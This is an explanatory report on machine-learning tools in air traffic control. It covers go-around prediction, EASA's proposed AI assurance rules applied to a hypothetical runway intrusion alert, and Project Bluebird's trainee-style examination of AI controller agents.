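The false warning at four miles is more troubling because it came true as a result of the controller acting on it. The controller decided not to clear the departure for take-off, which left it blocking the runway, so the arrival had to go around. In service, nobody would know whether the arrival would otherwise have landed, and a simple count of warnings followed by go-arounds would include the mistake as a success. A model later trained on that record would learn that ordinary approaches lead to go-arounds. Engineers would have to separate go-arounds that pilots began from those that controllers ordered,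 and even then they couldn't tell which of the ordered ones had been unnecessary.

A needless go-around can also create risk. At the simulation's approach speed of 135 knots, an aircraft four miles out is less than two minutes from a runway where another aircraft is standing. If the crew miss the go-around instruction because someone else is transmitting, the controller has to repeat it in the time left. The crew then climb away, and the controller has to fit them back into the arrival stream, perhaps between aircraft that were already close together.

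In the simulation reported in SESAR Joint Undertaking's *RPAS and AI in Aviation* (2022), false warnings didn't bring the two simulated aircraft too close together. The paper states that even false predictions have no negative effects on safety, but the simulation doesn't support so broad a claim, because it included no third aircraft and left out loss of control and collisions with the ground. The paper also says that the safety findings can't easily be generalised beyond the scenario and that the study didn't consider human factors.

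### The safety assessment and later work

SafeOPS also assessed the risks in workshops, using EUROCONTROL's accident-incident model, which breaks an accident into the events and failed barriers that lead to it. The team considered how a warning would change each event and barrier. Beller and colleagues report that a warning would give controllers more time to understand the traffic and plan, which should smooth their workload and reduce errors.

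The assessment identified two risks, both of which the team considered highly unlikely. A controller might become too confident that an aircraft would land or go around and issue clearances on that basis. A controller might also cancel a take-off clearance, which could lead to an aircraft running off the runway as it braked. The risk of overconfidence casts doubt on the simulation study's assumption that missing a go-around is equivalent to having no tool, which is true only if controllers don't read the lack of a warning as a sign that the aircraft will land.

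The team left open how many false warnings the benefits would justify. A simple version of the calculation compares the benefit of a correct warning (B) with the cost of a false one (C). If the chance of a go-around is p, a warning is worthwhile when:

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (B + C)

If the benefit of a correct warning equals the harm of a false one, the tool should warn when the probability of a go-around reaches 50%. If the benefit is nine times the harm, it should warn at 10%. A threshold of 90% is best only if the harm is nine times the benefit. The controllers' preference for reliable warnings may still be right, because frequent false warnings would reduce the benefit of every later one. The benefit and harm also depend on traffic. A warning has little benefit when no departure is waiting, so a tool could give no warnings at those times and use a lower threshold when a departure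 is about to line up.

Beller, Özer and colleagues (2024) addressed the narrow scope of the team's earlier simulations in *Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling*, which presents a way to estimate how often the new procedures would lead to a loss of separation. Subset simulation reaches rare failures in stages. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 runs, the method can find the worst tenth of runs, explore similar conditions to find the worst tenth of those, and do so once more (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). This takes far fewer runs than waiting for failures to occur by chance. The method can cover many speeds, weights and timings, but it relies on programmed controllers, which don't get distracted or lose trust in the tool.

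Amsterdam's Schiphol airport has taken a less ambitious approach. Flight Safety Foundation describes the airport's Go-Around Detection System, a safety net that alerts the controller once a go-around has begun. It can't help the controller decide whether to release a departure, but it avoids most of the difficulty of predicting a rare event because the aircraft is already climbing. It can also alert the controller before a busy crew reports the go-around.

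### Adviser or teammate

SafeOPS's tool is an adviser that gives a warning and leaves the decision to the controller. Controllers asked to see the factors behind a prediction on request, but they couldn't discuss alternatives with the tool. ISA goes further by applying its own proposal if nobody objects, but it can't negotiate either. A teammate might suggest that the departure could still go first if the next arrival slowed by ten knots, then work out a new plan if the controller rejected that.

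In *Human-AI Teaming*, Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025) conclude that current automation is not advanced enough for effective teaming. They work on JARVIS, another European project, which is developing assistants for cockpits, air traffic control and airports, according to CORDIS. They define teaming as requiring a person and software to depend on each other and adjust as they pursue a common goal, and neither ISA nor SafeOPS's tool meets that definition.

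The finding is plausible, but the evidence behind it is thin. The team compared American guidance with the results of a 25-minute workshop for 20 people at a project management meeting. Participants included managers and communications staff as well as engineers, and the group that listed the most challenges won a badge. A workshop like this is a reasonable way to collect concerns, but it can't measure how well any assistant works with a controller. Project members also differ in how strictly they use the language of teamwork, since the coordinator, quoted in CORDIS's *Increasing the trustworthiness of AI in aviation*, already describes the assistants as collaborating with people.

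An adviser may suit a tower better than a teammate. A controller can ignore advice without having to work out what the software will do next. If software can change its priorities or take over tasks, the controller has to keep track of those changes as well as the traffic. Kirwan found little reason to make software seem human, citing an experiment in which people worked better with an AI when they knew it was one. The case for a teammate would be stronger if it could take over routine work during an emergency without needing much supervision.

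### Who answers for an accepted proposal

Kirwan argues that only people can bear responsibility, because AI is computer code. In both projects, the controller remains in charge. This could leave controllers in a double bind, because after an accident a court may ask why they didn't recognise bad advice or why they ignored good advice. European law supports a "just culture", in which aviation learns from honest mistakes instead of punishing them, but Kirwan warns that there is little legal precedent for mistakes involving AI.

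Controllers can fairly be held responsible for what they can check. Before clearing an aircraft to take off, they can scan the runway and judge the distance to the next arrival, and they should still have to do this when ISA has put the departure first.

Controllers cannot always check the reasoning behind a proposal. If ISA applied a new order after ten seconds (an illustrative figure), the controller could read the short explanation but not the detailed one, which can take a minute. With SafeOPS, the controller may see nothing unusual about an aircraft four miles away and has to rely on the tool's track record. The provider chose the threshold and approved the training, so it should be accountable for whether that record justifies acting on a warning.

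Investigators would need to know what the controller saw and for how long. Kirwan's requirements include logs that help explain failures. For ISA, those logs should show whether the controller accepted a sequence or it took effect because the time ran out.

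## Europe's proposed AI rules applied to a runway intrusion alert

The European Union has no aviation rule yet on what evidence a provider must supply for a machine-learning tool used in a control tower. EASA published its first proposal for one, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal and EASA's earlier guidance are detailed enough to work out roughly what a developer would have to show for a tool such as an alert that uses video and radio speech to warn the controller of a vehicle on the runway.

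### What EASA has proposed

EASA wrote the notice in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and expects the notice to maintain the current level of safety. It contains detailed specifications, called DS.AI, and advice on how to comply. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone regulation website, outlines the main provisions. The specifications apply to EASA's Levels 1 and 2. They exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in service, hybrid AI with a high safety impact, and AI verification tools whose output no person checks independently. Developers would sort hazards into five classes, from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no effect), estimate how often each hazard could occur, and work to an assurance level that depends on the risk.

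AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that notice 2025-07 would be open for comment for three months. EASA's consultation list gives a closing date of 10 March 2026, a month later than first planned. EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second notice is meant to connect the general specifications to existing aviation rules. According to 120magl, that notice was due in 2026, but it wasn't on the consultation list by late July, and EASA's September paper doesn't list it among the agency's recent publications. The September paper still describes notice 2025-07 as a proposal and doesn't report how EASA answered the comments. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by an EASA representative, places the rulemaking in a phase that lasts until 2027. A provider planning an alert at the end of 2026 can therefore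 use the proposal to anticipate EASA's questions, but can't yet get approval under it.

### Where the rules would fit

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation law, so that the European Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. A tower provider would therefore meet them mainly through aviation law and deal with aviation authorities.

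The law behind the proposal was under revision during the consultation. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the AI Act and the Basic Regulation to simplify the AI rules. A European Parliament committee has since reported on it.

Regulation 2017/373 already requires air navigation providers to assess the safety of changes. Before introducing new equipment or procedures, a provider identifies the hazards, sets safety criteria, analyses the risks and decides what to monitor afterwards. The competent authority can choose to review the change before it enters service. A runway alert would need this assessment even if it contained no AI. The new specifications would call for further evidence about its machine-learned parts. The terms of reference for EASA's rulemaking include Regulation 2017/373 among the rules to adapt, along with those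 on ground equipment, aerodromes and controllers' licences.

Ground equipment has its own approval system under Regulation 2023/1768. Depending on what the equipment does, it needs a certificate from EASA, a declaration by an approved design organisation or a statement of compliance. An alert meant to help prevent collisions would probably need a certificate, though EASA would have to confirm that. The manufacturer would then be responsible for the design and the provider for its use at a particular airport, much as American digital towers need both design approval and commissioning.

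Developers also expect a technical standard from EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August and September 2025. The working group has since changed the title from a "process standard" for products "implementing AI" to "considerations" for systems that use machine learning, which suggests a narrower scope. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) recorded the same status on 2 October. Reports with supporting information and worked examples are due by mid-2027, so the first developers to apply the standard may not have them.

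### Learning assurance and the MLEAP project

Conventional safety engineering follows a V-shaped process. Engineers break requirements into parts on the left side of the V, build the parts at the bottom, and test them in increasingly large combinations on the right. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) describes a W-shaped version for machine learning. Engineers gather data, train a model and verify it in the first half of the W, then implement it on the equipment that will run it and verify it again in the second. The second check matters because engineers often compress a model to make it faster, for example by storing its internal numbers with less precision. A van that scored 0.51 on the training computer might score 0.49 in the tower and fall below the threshold for an alert.

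The W-shaped process depends on an operational design domain, the conditions under which the learned part must work as expected. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), developers use this domain to select, collect and prepare the data.

EASA's MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) research project worked on practical methods for three parts of this process: whether a model's results generalise to new data, whether its data are complete and representative, and whether the algorithm and model are robust. EASA calls these topics central to making AI assurance practicable. The project considered speech-to-text and vision models, but EASA's summary of it gives no pass mark for either.

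The two kinds of model differ greatly in how easily developers can show generalisation. A standard statistical result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives an upper limit on a model's true error rate from a test on n independent examples that nobody used for training. With 95% confidence:

true error rate ≤ error rate in the test + √(ln 20 / 2n)

For n = 15,000, the last term is one percentage point. A tower with 120 radio transmissions an hour would reach 15,000 in 125 hours, although transmissions by the same speaker aren't fully independent. But few airports will record 15,000 vehicles entering the runway without permission. A team could stage 100 such entries, but the last term would then be 12 percentage points. Exact methods give tighter limits for small tests, but they can't make up for having so much less data.

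Later work shows that the problem of complete data is still unsolved. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA, in its 2024 concept paper, asks for evidence that there are no safety gaps anywhere in the operational design domain. The 2026 paper suggests dividing the range of conditions into small blocks and checking that each contains data and that the system behaves stably within it, but this becomes hard as the number of conditions grows.

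### An alert that uses video and speech

Suppose a remote tower serves a small airport whose single runway is numbered 12 in one direction. The alert has a video detector that finds vehicles and a speech recogniser that extracts clearances and permissions from the radio. Hand-written rules combine the two outputs:

| Video | Radio speech | What the controller sees |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle on the runway | No permission recognised | Red box, "Vehicle, no permission recognised" |
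| Vehicle on the runway | Permission recognised, no aircraft cleared to use the runway | Amber box with the vehicle's callsign |
| Vehicle on the runway | Permission recognised, aircraft cleared to land or take off | Red box with both callsigns |
| No vehicle visible | Vehicle has permission and hasn't reported leaving | Amber text, "Checker 2 not reported clear", which turns red when an aircraft is cleared |
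| Vehicle on the runway | No usable audio | Red box, "No speech check" |
| No usable picture | Any | Grey runway, "No video check" |

Speech makes the tool more useful, because without it every routine inspection would raise a red alert. The fourth row also covers a van that the camera can't see. But because speech can turn a red box amber, a speech recognition error can weaken a correct video alert.

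The next table sets out nine steps for building the safety argument. The second column describes what EASA asks for in its framework, and the third gives the source for that description. The last column is illustrative, as are the numbers in the rest of the example.

| Step | What the framework asks for | Described by | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and human role | The task, the decisions it may influence, its limits and the uses to avoid | EASA | A written definition, and simulator trials of whether controllers can respond in time |
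| Operational design domain | Defined conditions, with no safety gaps inside them | *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* | A count of tests for each block of conditions |
| Hazards | The class and likelihood of each hazard, and an assurance level | 120magl | A safety assessment that uses measured miss rates |
| Data | Representative, traceable data and independent data sets | Halldale | Synchronised recordings, with whole days kept for testing |
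| Training and verification | A model verified to perform its function at a suitable level | EASA | One test of the final model by a separate team |
| Robustness | Evidence for normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions | EASA | Staged intrusions in rain, glare and radio noise |
| Explanation | Explanations that suit the safety and operational context | EASA | Trials that include wrong alerts |
| Monitoring and fallback | Performance indicators, detection of deviations and traceable records | Halldale | Monthly detection rates and deliberate faults |
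| Changes | Offline learning and controlled, documented updates | Halldale | A replay of recorded events through the whole tool |

### Intended use, human role and operating conditions

The alert only supports the controller's perception, so it belongs in EASA's category 1A. If it also blocked landing clearances automatically, it would move to Level 2. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035, which is a commercial reason to avoid that move. The developer should also state that the lack of an alert doesn't mean the runway is empty. A provider that later let controllers skip their scan when no alert appeared would be using the tool in a way nobody had assessed.

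EASA suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. For this alert, the answer depends on time. If detection takes one second, the controller needs three to look, the radio call takes four and the crew need five to start climbing, an aircraft flying at two miles a minute covers about 800 metres in those 13 seconds. If the controller has to wait five seconds for another pilot to finish talking, the distance increases to about 1,100 metres. Simulator trials should measure these times, including the wait for a busy frequency.

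The developer might define the operating conditions by listing four kinds of light, five kinds of weather, six parts of the runway and five kinds of vehicle, which make 4 × 5 × 6 × 5 = 600 blocks. Showing with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95% in a block takes 59 tests without a miss, by the same calculation as for Heathrow's arrivals, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Doing this for every block would take 35,400 tests for video alone. The speech recogniser has its own conditions, such as three levels of radio noise, four groups of speakers and five kinds of message, which make 60 blocks. Testing every combination of video and speech conditions would mean 36,000 blocks and over two million tests.

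Testing the two models separately requires only 660 blocks and about 39,000 tests. This is a strong practical argument for late fusion, which keeps the models separate. The developer still needs some joint tests, especially in conditions such as heavy rain that can affect both the camera and the radio. Even full coverage includes only the conditions that somebody listed. For example, if a new solar farm reflects low sun into the camera and nobody listed its glare, the detector could fail every clear evening even though every block is full of data.

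### Hazards and the limits of the proposal's scope

The most serious hazard is a vehicle that neither the tool nor the controller notices while an aircraft is landing. Suppose vehicles enter the runway without permission four times a year, and in one case in 20 an aircraft is less than two minutes from landing. This combination occurs 0.2 times a year. A controller working without the tool misses one vehicle in ten, so one of these cases goes unnoticed once in 50 years on average.

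The tool misses 5% of the vehicles. If controllers act on every alert and still notice nine in ten of the vehicles that the tool misses, the rate becomes:

0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year, or once in 1,000 years

But controllers may scan less carefully once they have the tool. If they miss 40% of the vehicles the tool misses, an unnoticed case occurs once in 250 years. That is still a large improvement over working without the tool, but the result could be different at dusk. If the tool misses 30% of vehicles in poor light, 12% go unnoticed by both (0.3 × 0.4), compared with 10% without the tool. The alert would then make the runway more dangerous at dusk even though it improved the yearly average. A safety assessment therefore needs to measure miss rates in particular conditions and how controllers scan when the tool is on.

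For a tower open 16 hours a day, 0.001 cases a year is about 1.7 in ten million operating hours. According to 120magl, "extremely improbable", the least frequent of the proposed likelihood classes, means less than one in a billion hours. The illustrative rate is about 170 times higher, though not every unnoticed vehicle would lead to a collision, since the crew might see it or the vehicle might leave the runway in time.

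It isn't clear whether the tool falls within the proposal's scope, because a runway collision could kill everyone on board an aircraft. The developer would argue that a missed alert can't cause a collision by itself, since the controller still has to scan the runway. That argument is reasonable if the tool is an extra check, but weaker if the provider uses it to justify fewer staff or closer spacing between aircraft, because the controller may then have less time to catch the tool's mistakes.

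The proposed rules also exclude hybrid AI, which 120magl describes as a combination of symbolic reasoning and machine learning. This raises a difficulty because the alert combines learned models with hand-written rules. Six display rules are probably ordinary software, but a larger set used to infer the intentions of vehicles and aircraft might not be. EASA encourages early, non-binding technical discussions, and a developer should use one to settle whether the alert counts as hybrid AI before collecting data.

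### Data, training and independent verification

Each joint test needs video and audio of the same event with accurate times. If the video clock ran four seconds ahead, a van that entered two seconds before receiving permission would appear to enter two seconds after it, and the test would mark an unauthorised entry as authorised. Engineers can check the clocks at the start of each recording, for example by flashing a light in front of the camera while sending a tone over the radio.

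Pairing video from one day with audio from another would be cheaper and could provide many more combinations. This is a fair way to test the display rules, but it can hide conditions that cause both models to fail. A storm, for example, puts rain on the camera lens and adds noise in the cockpit. If the team replaces the storm audio with audio from a calm day, the test will be easier than the real conditions were.

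Halldale quotes EASA as requiring the training, validation and test data sets to be independent. For this tool, the team should split the data by day or season, because splitting it randomly by frame would put near-copies of training images in the test set. Reserving one whole winter for testing would better show how the detector performs in new snow conditions.

If software draws provisional boxes for the training data, the developer must show that the labels are reliable. In its September paper, EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. Checking one box in a hundred would not meet that condition, so a developer who relied on such spot checks would probably also have to qualify the labelling tool.

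The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, told Halldale that professionals' data should be used only with their specific collective consent and a legal agreement on compensation. A developer who used recordings of pilots' voices and accepted those terms would need to track which recordings each model version had used, in case the agreement ended.

After training, a separate team should test the final model on data that the developers haven't seen. Otherwise the developers can get a good result by trying many models. Suppose they test 20 models on 100 intrusions, and each model has a true recall of 90%. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, the best one will probably find about 95 intrusions by luck. Reporting that score would make its miss rate look like 5% instead of 10%.

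EUROCAE's working group describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". That description doesn't quite fit a frozen detector, which can produce the same output every time it receives the same image on the same equipment. The difficulty is predicting its output for an untested image.

### Robustness and contradictory inputs

A robust detector gives the same answer despite small or irrelevant changes in the picture. To measure this, testers can add increasing amounts of blur, glare or camera shake to recordings of staged intrusions and note where recall falls below 95%. In service, the tool can then switch to "No video check" before the real picture becomes that poor. Artificial blur doesn't look quite like a wet lens, so the team should repeat some of the tests with water on the glass.

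*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that EASA also expects stable behaviour in edge and corner cases. An edge case has one condition near the limit of the design domain, such as very low light. A corner case has several at once, such as a small grey van on wet concrete at dusk.

Contradictory inputs need separate tests because each model may appear to be working normally. Suppose the controller says, "Checker two, hold short of runway one two", but the software transcribes "hold short of" as "enter". The van then crosses the line by mistake. The detector finds it, but the display shows an amber box because the tool has recorded permission to enter. The amber box looks to the controller like confirmation that the van is where it should be.

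The rules could require the driver's readback to match the instruction before the tool records any permission. If the recogniser makes this mistake in 1% of instructions and 1% of readbacks, and the errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 exchanges. Noise that lasts through both transmissions makes a double error more likely. A missed readback would also leave an authorised van with a red box, though this is the safer error provided it is rare.

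Rules of this kind are easy to test exhaustively. If video has three possible states (vehicle, no vehicle and no picture) and speech has four (no permission, permission, permission with an aircraft cleared, and no audio), there are only 12 combinations. Engineers can check the display for each combination and for each of the 132 possible transitions from one to another. They can't test every possible picture or transmission.

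### What the explanation should tell the controller

According to 120magl, the proposal requires operational explainability, meaning that operators can learn why a system made a recommendation. For the alert, a red box at the vehicle's position and a few words would probably be enough. Those words should be "No permission recognised" rather than "No permission", which would be false if the controller had given permission and the software had missed it. The longer wording also reminds the controller that the recogniser may be wrong.

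If a trial includes wrong alerts, it is most important to include wrong amber boxes, because controllers may take the box as reassurance that they can ignore a vehicle. If controllers check the runway less often when they see a callsign beside the box, designers should remove the callsign or require a separate confirmation.

Incident investigators would need a much fuller record: the video, audio, transcript, scores, software versions and exact display, all with matching times.

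### Monitoring, fallback and updates

EASA, quoted by Halldale, says that organisations will have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. Real intrusions are too rare to give a useful monthly figure, but organisations can use authorised inspections to test the video detector regularly. Whenever speech and inspection logs show that a driver received permission to enter the runway, the detector should find a vehicle soon afterwards.

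Suppose vans inspect the runway six times a day, or 180 times a month, and the detector normally finds 98% of them. It should miss three or four a month. If it misses 12, chance is unlikely to be the cause, because an unchanged detector would miss that many in fewer than one month in 2,000. Engineers should then look for a dirty lens, a camera that has moved or a new kind of van. A good result is weaker evidence, because inspection vans are usually bright, familiar and fitted with flashing lights. The detector could still find them after becoming worse at finding a dark private car.

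The tool also needs checks that work within seconds. It could look for fixed objects, such as runway signs, and show "No video check" when it can't find them. For audio, the radio system could send a regular test signal so that the tool can distinguish a quiet frequency from a broken connection. Engineers would disconnect each input and time how long the warning takes to appear. Controllers would then practise working without the tool, because the fallback relies on their scan and fails if they have lost the habit of scanning.

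The fallback can increase the controller's workload even when the tool follows its rules. If the audio fails during an inspection by two vans, both boxes turn red. A red box could then mark either an authorised van or an intruder, so the controller has to call the drivers. A provider might suspend inspections whenever the speech check is unavailable.

EASA's proposal would require developers to freeze the tool's models, as NATS does at Heathrow, and to introduce each new version through a controlled change. With two models, updating one can cause a fault even if the new version is better. Suppose a new recogniser makes half as many errors but writes "12" where the previous version wrote "one two". If the display rules search only for the words, they will no longer find permission for runway 12, and every inspection will trigger a red alert. A test of the recogniser's word error rate might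 accept both spellings and miss the problem.

Engineers can find such faults by replaying synchronised recordings through the old and new versions of the whole tool and examining every difference in the alerts. They should also check that the new version is no slower, since late transcripts would cause false red alerts. The provider would then decide what further assessment the change needed under Regulation 2017/373. It should also keep the old version ready in case the new one causes trouble.

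### Cost, vagueness and the limits of testing

120magl lists initial compliance costs and immature assurance methods among the proposal's challenges. A small airport might not be able to afford compliance. Staging all 35,400 video tests at five minutes each would take 2,950 hours, or more than a year of eight-hour days, and the team couldn't produce the required weather on demand. A manufacturer could spread most of the cost over many airports, leaving each provider to test its own camera positions, vehicles and local conditions.

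EASA's main answer is proportionality. In its September paper, it says the effort should match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system, and that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit. This is a good reason not to demand perfection from an alert that supplements an existing scan. In the example above, delaying a tool that reduced unnoticed cases from one in 50 years to one in 1,000 years would also carry a safety risk. But the developer can't use that benefit to avoid testing, because only tests can show that the tool achieves it.

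The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer at present. EASA sets objectives, but developers still have little regulatory guidance on which tools and methods satisfy them. A requirement for representative data doesn't establish whether 59 tests in a block are enough or whether 600 blocks are too few, so two competent assessors could reasonably disagree about the same evidence. EASA's technology-neutral approach should keep the specifications from becoming outdated quickly, and the second notice and ED-324 may supply more detail.

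*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* points out that no finite set of tests can prove correct behaviour for every possible input. Researchers have therefore developed formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to cover a whole range of inputs at once. A verification program called Reluplex proved ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Those networks took only a few numbers as input, such as distance and speed, whereas a high-definition colour image contains about six million. Nobody can write an exact mathematical definition of every picture that contains a van, either. For the alert, formal methods are more useful for checking the display rules and the effects of small, well-defined changes to an image.

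EASA deals with this limit partly by restricting what AI may do. It told Halldale that the framework initially limits the criticality of AI systems and prevents continuous learning in safety-related ones. It said monitoring is meant to find problems that testing missed. This approach is sensible for the runway alert if controllers can still catch its mistakes. Monitoring doesn't replace evidence gathered beforehand, because it may reveal a problem only after an accident.

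Pilots' groups want a firmer limit on AI's authority. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), a joint paper by ECA and the international federation of pilots' associations, calls for calibrated trust and explainable systems, with humans keeping full control and accountability. ECA told Halldale that it opposes rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. A Level 1A alert is compatible with that position, but parts of Level 2 may not be.

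ECA also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, that would rule out most image detectors based on neural networks, because engineers can't fully explain how millions of parameters produce a box around a van. EASA takes a more practical approach, asking for explanations that help the operator understand the system's limits and intervene, and for separate evidence of performance.

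### American and British policy

The FAA has also issued initial guidance on certifying AI, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes models frozen before use from models that keep learning, and favours introducing AI step by step through existing processes. The roadmap advises against describing AI in human terms, whereas EASA has categories for cooperation and collaboration between people and software. For a runway alert, this difference matters less than the lack of training data requirements in the FAA's digital tower drafts. The joint standard could bring the FAA's and EASA's approaches closer if both regulators accept it.

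In Britain, the CAA is still developing its guidance. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) sets out an assurance case for a digital model of British en-route airspace. It uses EASA's guidance for the machine-learned parts because that guidance is detailed and likely to align with the CAA's. The project isn't intended to meet future certification requirements, so it doesn't show what the CAA would accept. A developer could use the same test recordings and safety argument for a British tower, but would need to ask the CAA early what else it wanted.

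## Testing AI controllers with the trainee examination: Project Bluebird

Most tests of tower tools measure one part at a time, such as how often a detector finds a van. Project Bluebird, a British research project, puts software in charge of simulated traffic and has instructors mark it much as they would mark a trainee controller. According to NATS's *Project Bluebird*, more than 40 experts from NATS, the Alan Turing Institute (a national centre for AI research) and the University of Exeter work on it. Their software agents control en-route traffic, not aircraft at a tower, but the method is still relevant to towers because a tool whose parts all pass their tests can behave badly once traffic, timing and people interact.

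### The trainee course and its examination

New NATS controllers take a five-month course called Area Basic, which is based on the CAA's legal requirements. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) explains how the project adapted the course's practical examination for software. Trainees work through about 30 simulator exercises in Medway, a fictional sector (a block of airspace where one controller normally gives the instructions). They must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and hand each one to the next sector at an agreed height.

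Instructors grade trainees on six competencies. After 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the project kept four for assessing software: safety, controlling (how well the candidate directs aircraft), planning, and coordination with neighbouring sectors. It left out communication and human factors, which include a trainee's attitude and resilience after mistakes.

Agents can practise on the training exercises without limit, but the examination exercises stay hidden. In the examination, an agent controls traffic in three 30-minute runs. An instructor watches each run, writes a report and grades every competency on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and judges each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, and the assessor will probably overlook a small, isolated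 error but not a repeated one.

### How Hawk and Falcon did

The project has published results for two agents. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers wrote after interviewing experts. Falcon uses an evolutionary search to adjust the planned route and height of every aircraft until it finds an efficient solution that meets its safety constraints. Neither learned its behaviour from data, so their grades are weak evidence of how a learned agent would do. The project has also built agents with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes another agent due to take the same examination.

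| Agent and date | Judged satisfactory | Judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Both agents failed on safety even though neither let aircraft get closer than the minimum separation. The assessor found one unsafe clearance by Hawk and six cases in which it had failed to ensure separation. Suppose an aircraft is climbing through the level of another that will cross its path, and the two are forecast to pass six miles apart. Trainees learn to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two have passed. That instruction stays safe if the wind changes or the pilot responds slowly, whereas relying on the six miles may not. Counting only losses of separation would give both methods full marks,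 which is a good reason to have an instructor assess the agents.

Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, describe Hawk as close to a pass after the August round. It was missing only one competency, but that one is the most important and may be the hardest to fix. Hawk's developers had also revised its rules in response to the assessor's comments from January, and both rounds appear to have used the same three exercises, so some of the improvement may be specific to those exercises. Trainees can get any of 12 versions of the assessment, so running Hawk on the other nine would be a fairer test.

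In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS says one agent failed because developers had limited how far ahead it planned so it could keep up with the examination in real time. This was probably Falcon, since Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next instruction. Cannon blames processing power, not the agent's logic. That distinction helps developers, but controllers can't use good advice that arrives too late. A tower tool should therefore be examined on the computer that will run it in service.

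### Whether instructors can mark software

To check how consistently instructors mark, Carvell and colleagues mixed recordings of trainees and agents and had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 runs. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement between raters' rankings to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.64. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59. This agreement seems moderate, although Carvell and colleagues call it strong. It is well above chance, but a borderline grade could still depend on which instructor marked the run.

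The instructors marked the software about as consistently as they marked trainees. This is evidence that they can apply the marking scheme to an agent, but not that the scheme covers the mistakes an agent makes. If the instructors all watch for the errors trainees usually make, they could agree perfectly and still miss an error that trainees rarely make.

The scheme may also favour software that imitates people. Falcon scored lower than Hawk on controlling because it tends to choose highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable techniques that the college teaches. Predictability deserves marks because a person working beside the agent has to understand its plan and may have to take over, though the lower score would be unfair if the only question were whether the aircraft stayed apart. When Procter and colleagues had controllers watch both agents, the controllers found Falcon's complete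 plans informative but hard to take in. They usually found Hawk easier to follow, but were baffled when it kept assigning headings to an aircraft that could have resumed its own route.

### Whether the simulator is accurate enough

The grades mean little if the simulator is inaccurate. If an aircraft climbs faster than it would in the college's own simulator, a conflict the instructors built into the exercise may never arise, and the agent will get credit for avoiding it. The project runs its tests in a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the en-route airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages, based on records of more than 20 million flights. The twin also reproduces Medway.

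*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* sets out a separate assurance case for this simulator. Its main claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for training and testing agents, and it rests on four arguments, each of which depends on the one before:

1. The radar, weather, flight-plan and clearance data are accurate and relevant.
2. The virtual airspace represents those data correctly.
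3. The simulated flight paths match the recorded ones.
4. The twin and the agents exchange information correctly, and assessors can measure the agents' performance and understand their plans.

The case is unfinished and isn't yet presented as assurance of the twin. It covers only accuracy and realism, because a safety case for live use would need stricter thresholds and a search for ways the system could fail.

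The third argument has the clearest evidence. The team gave the twin the same instructions, at the same times, as in recordings of trainees' examination runs, and compared the aircraft's positions with those in the recordings. College instructors suggested error limits of 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, half the required separation, because smaller errors were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict.

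| Examination exercise | Trainee runs compared | Aircraft within the limits | Average horizontal error | Average vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet |

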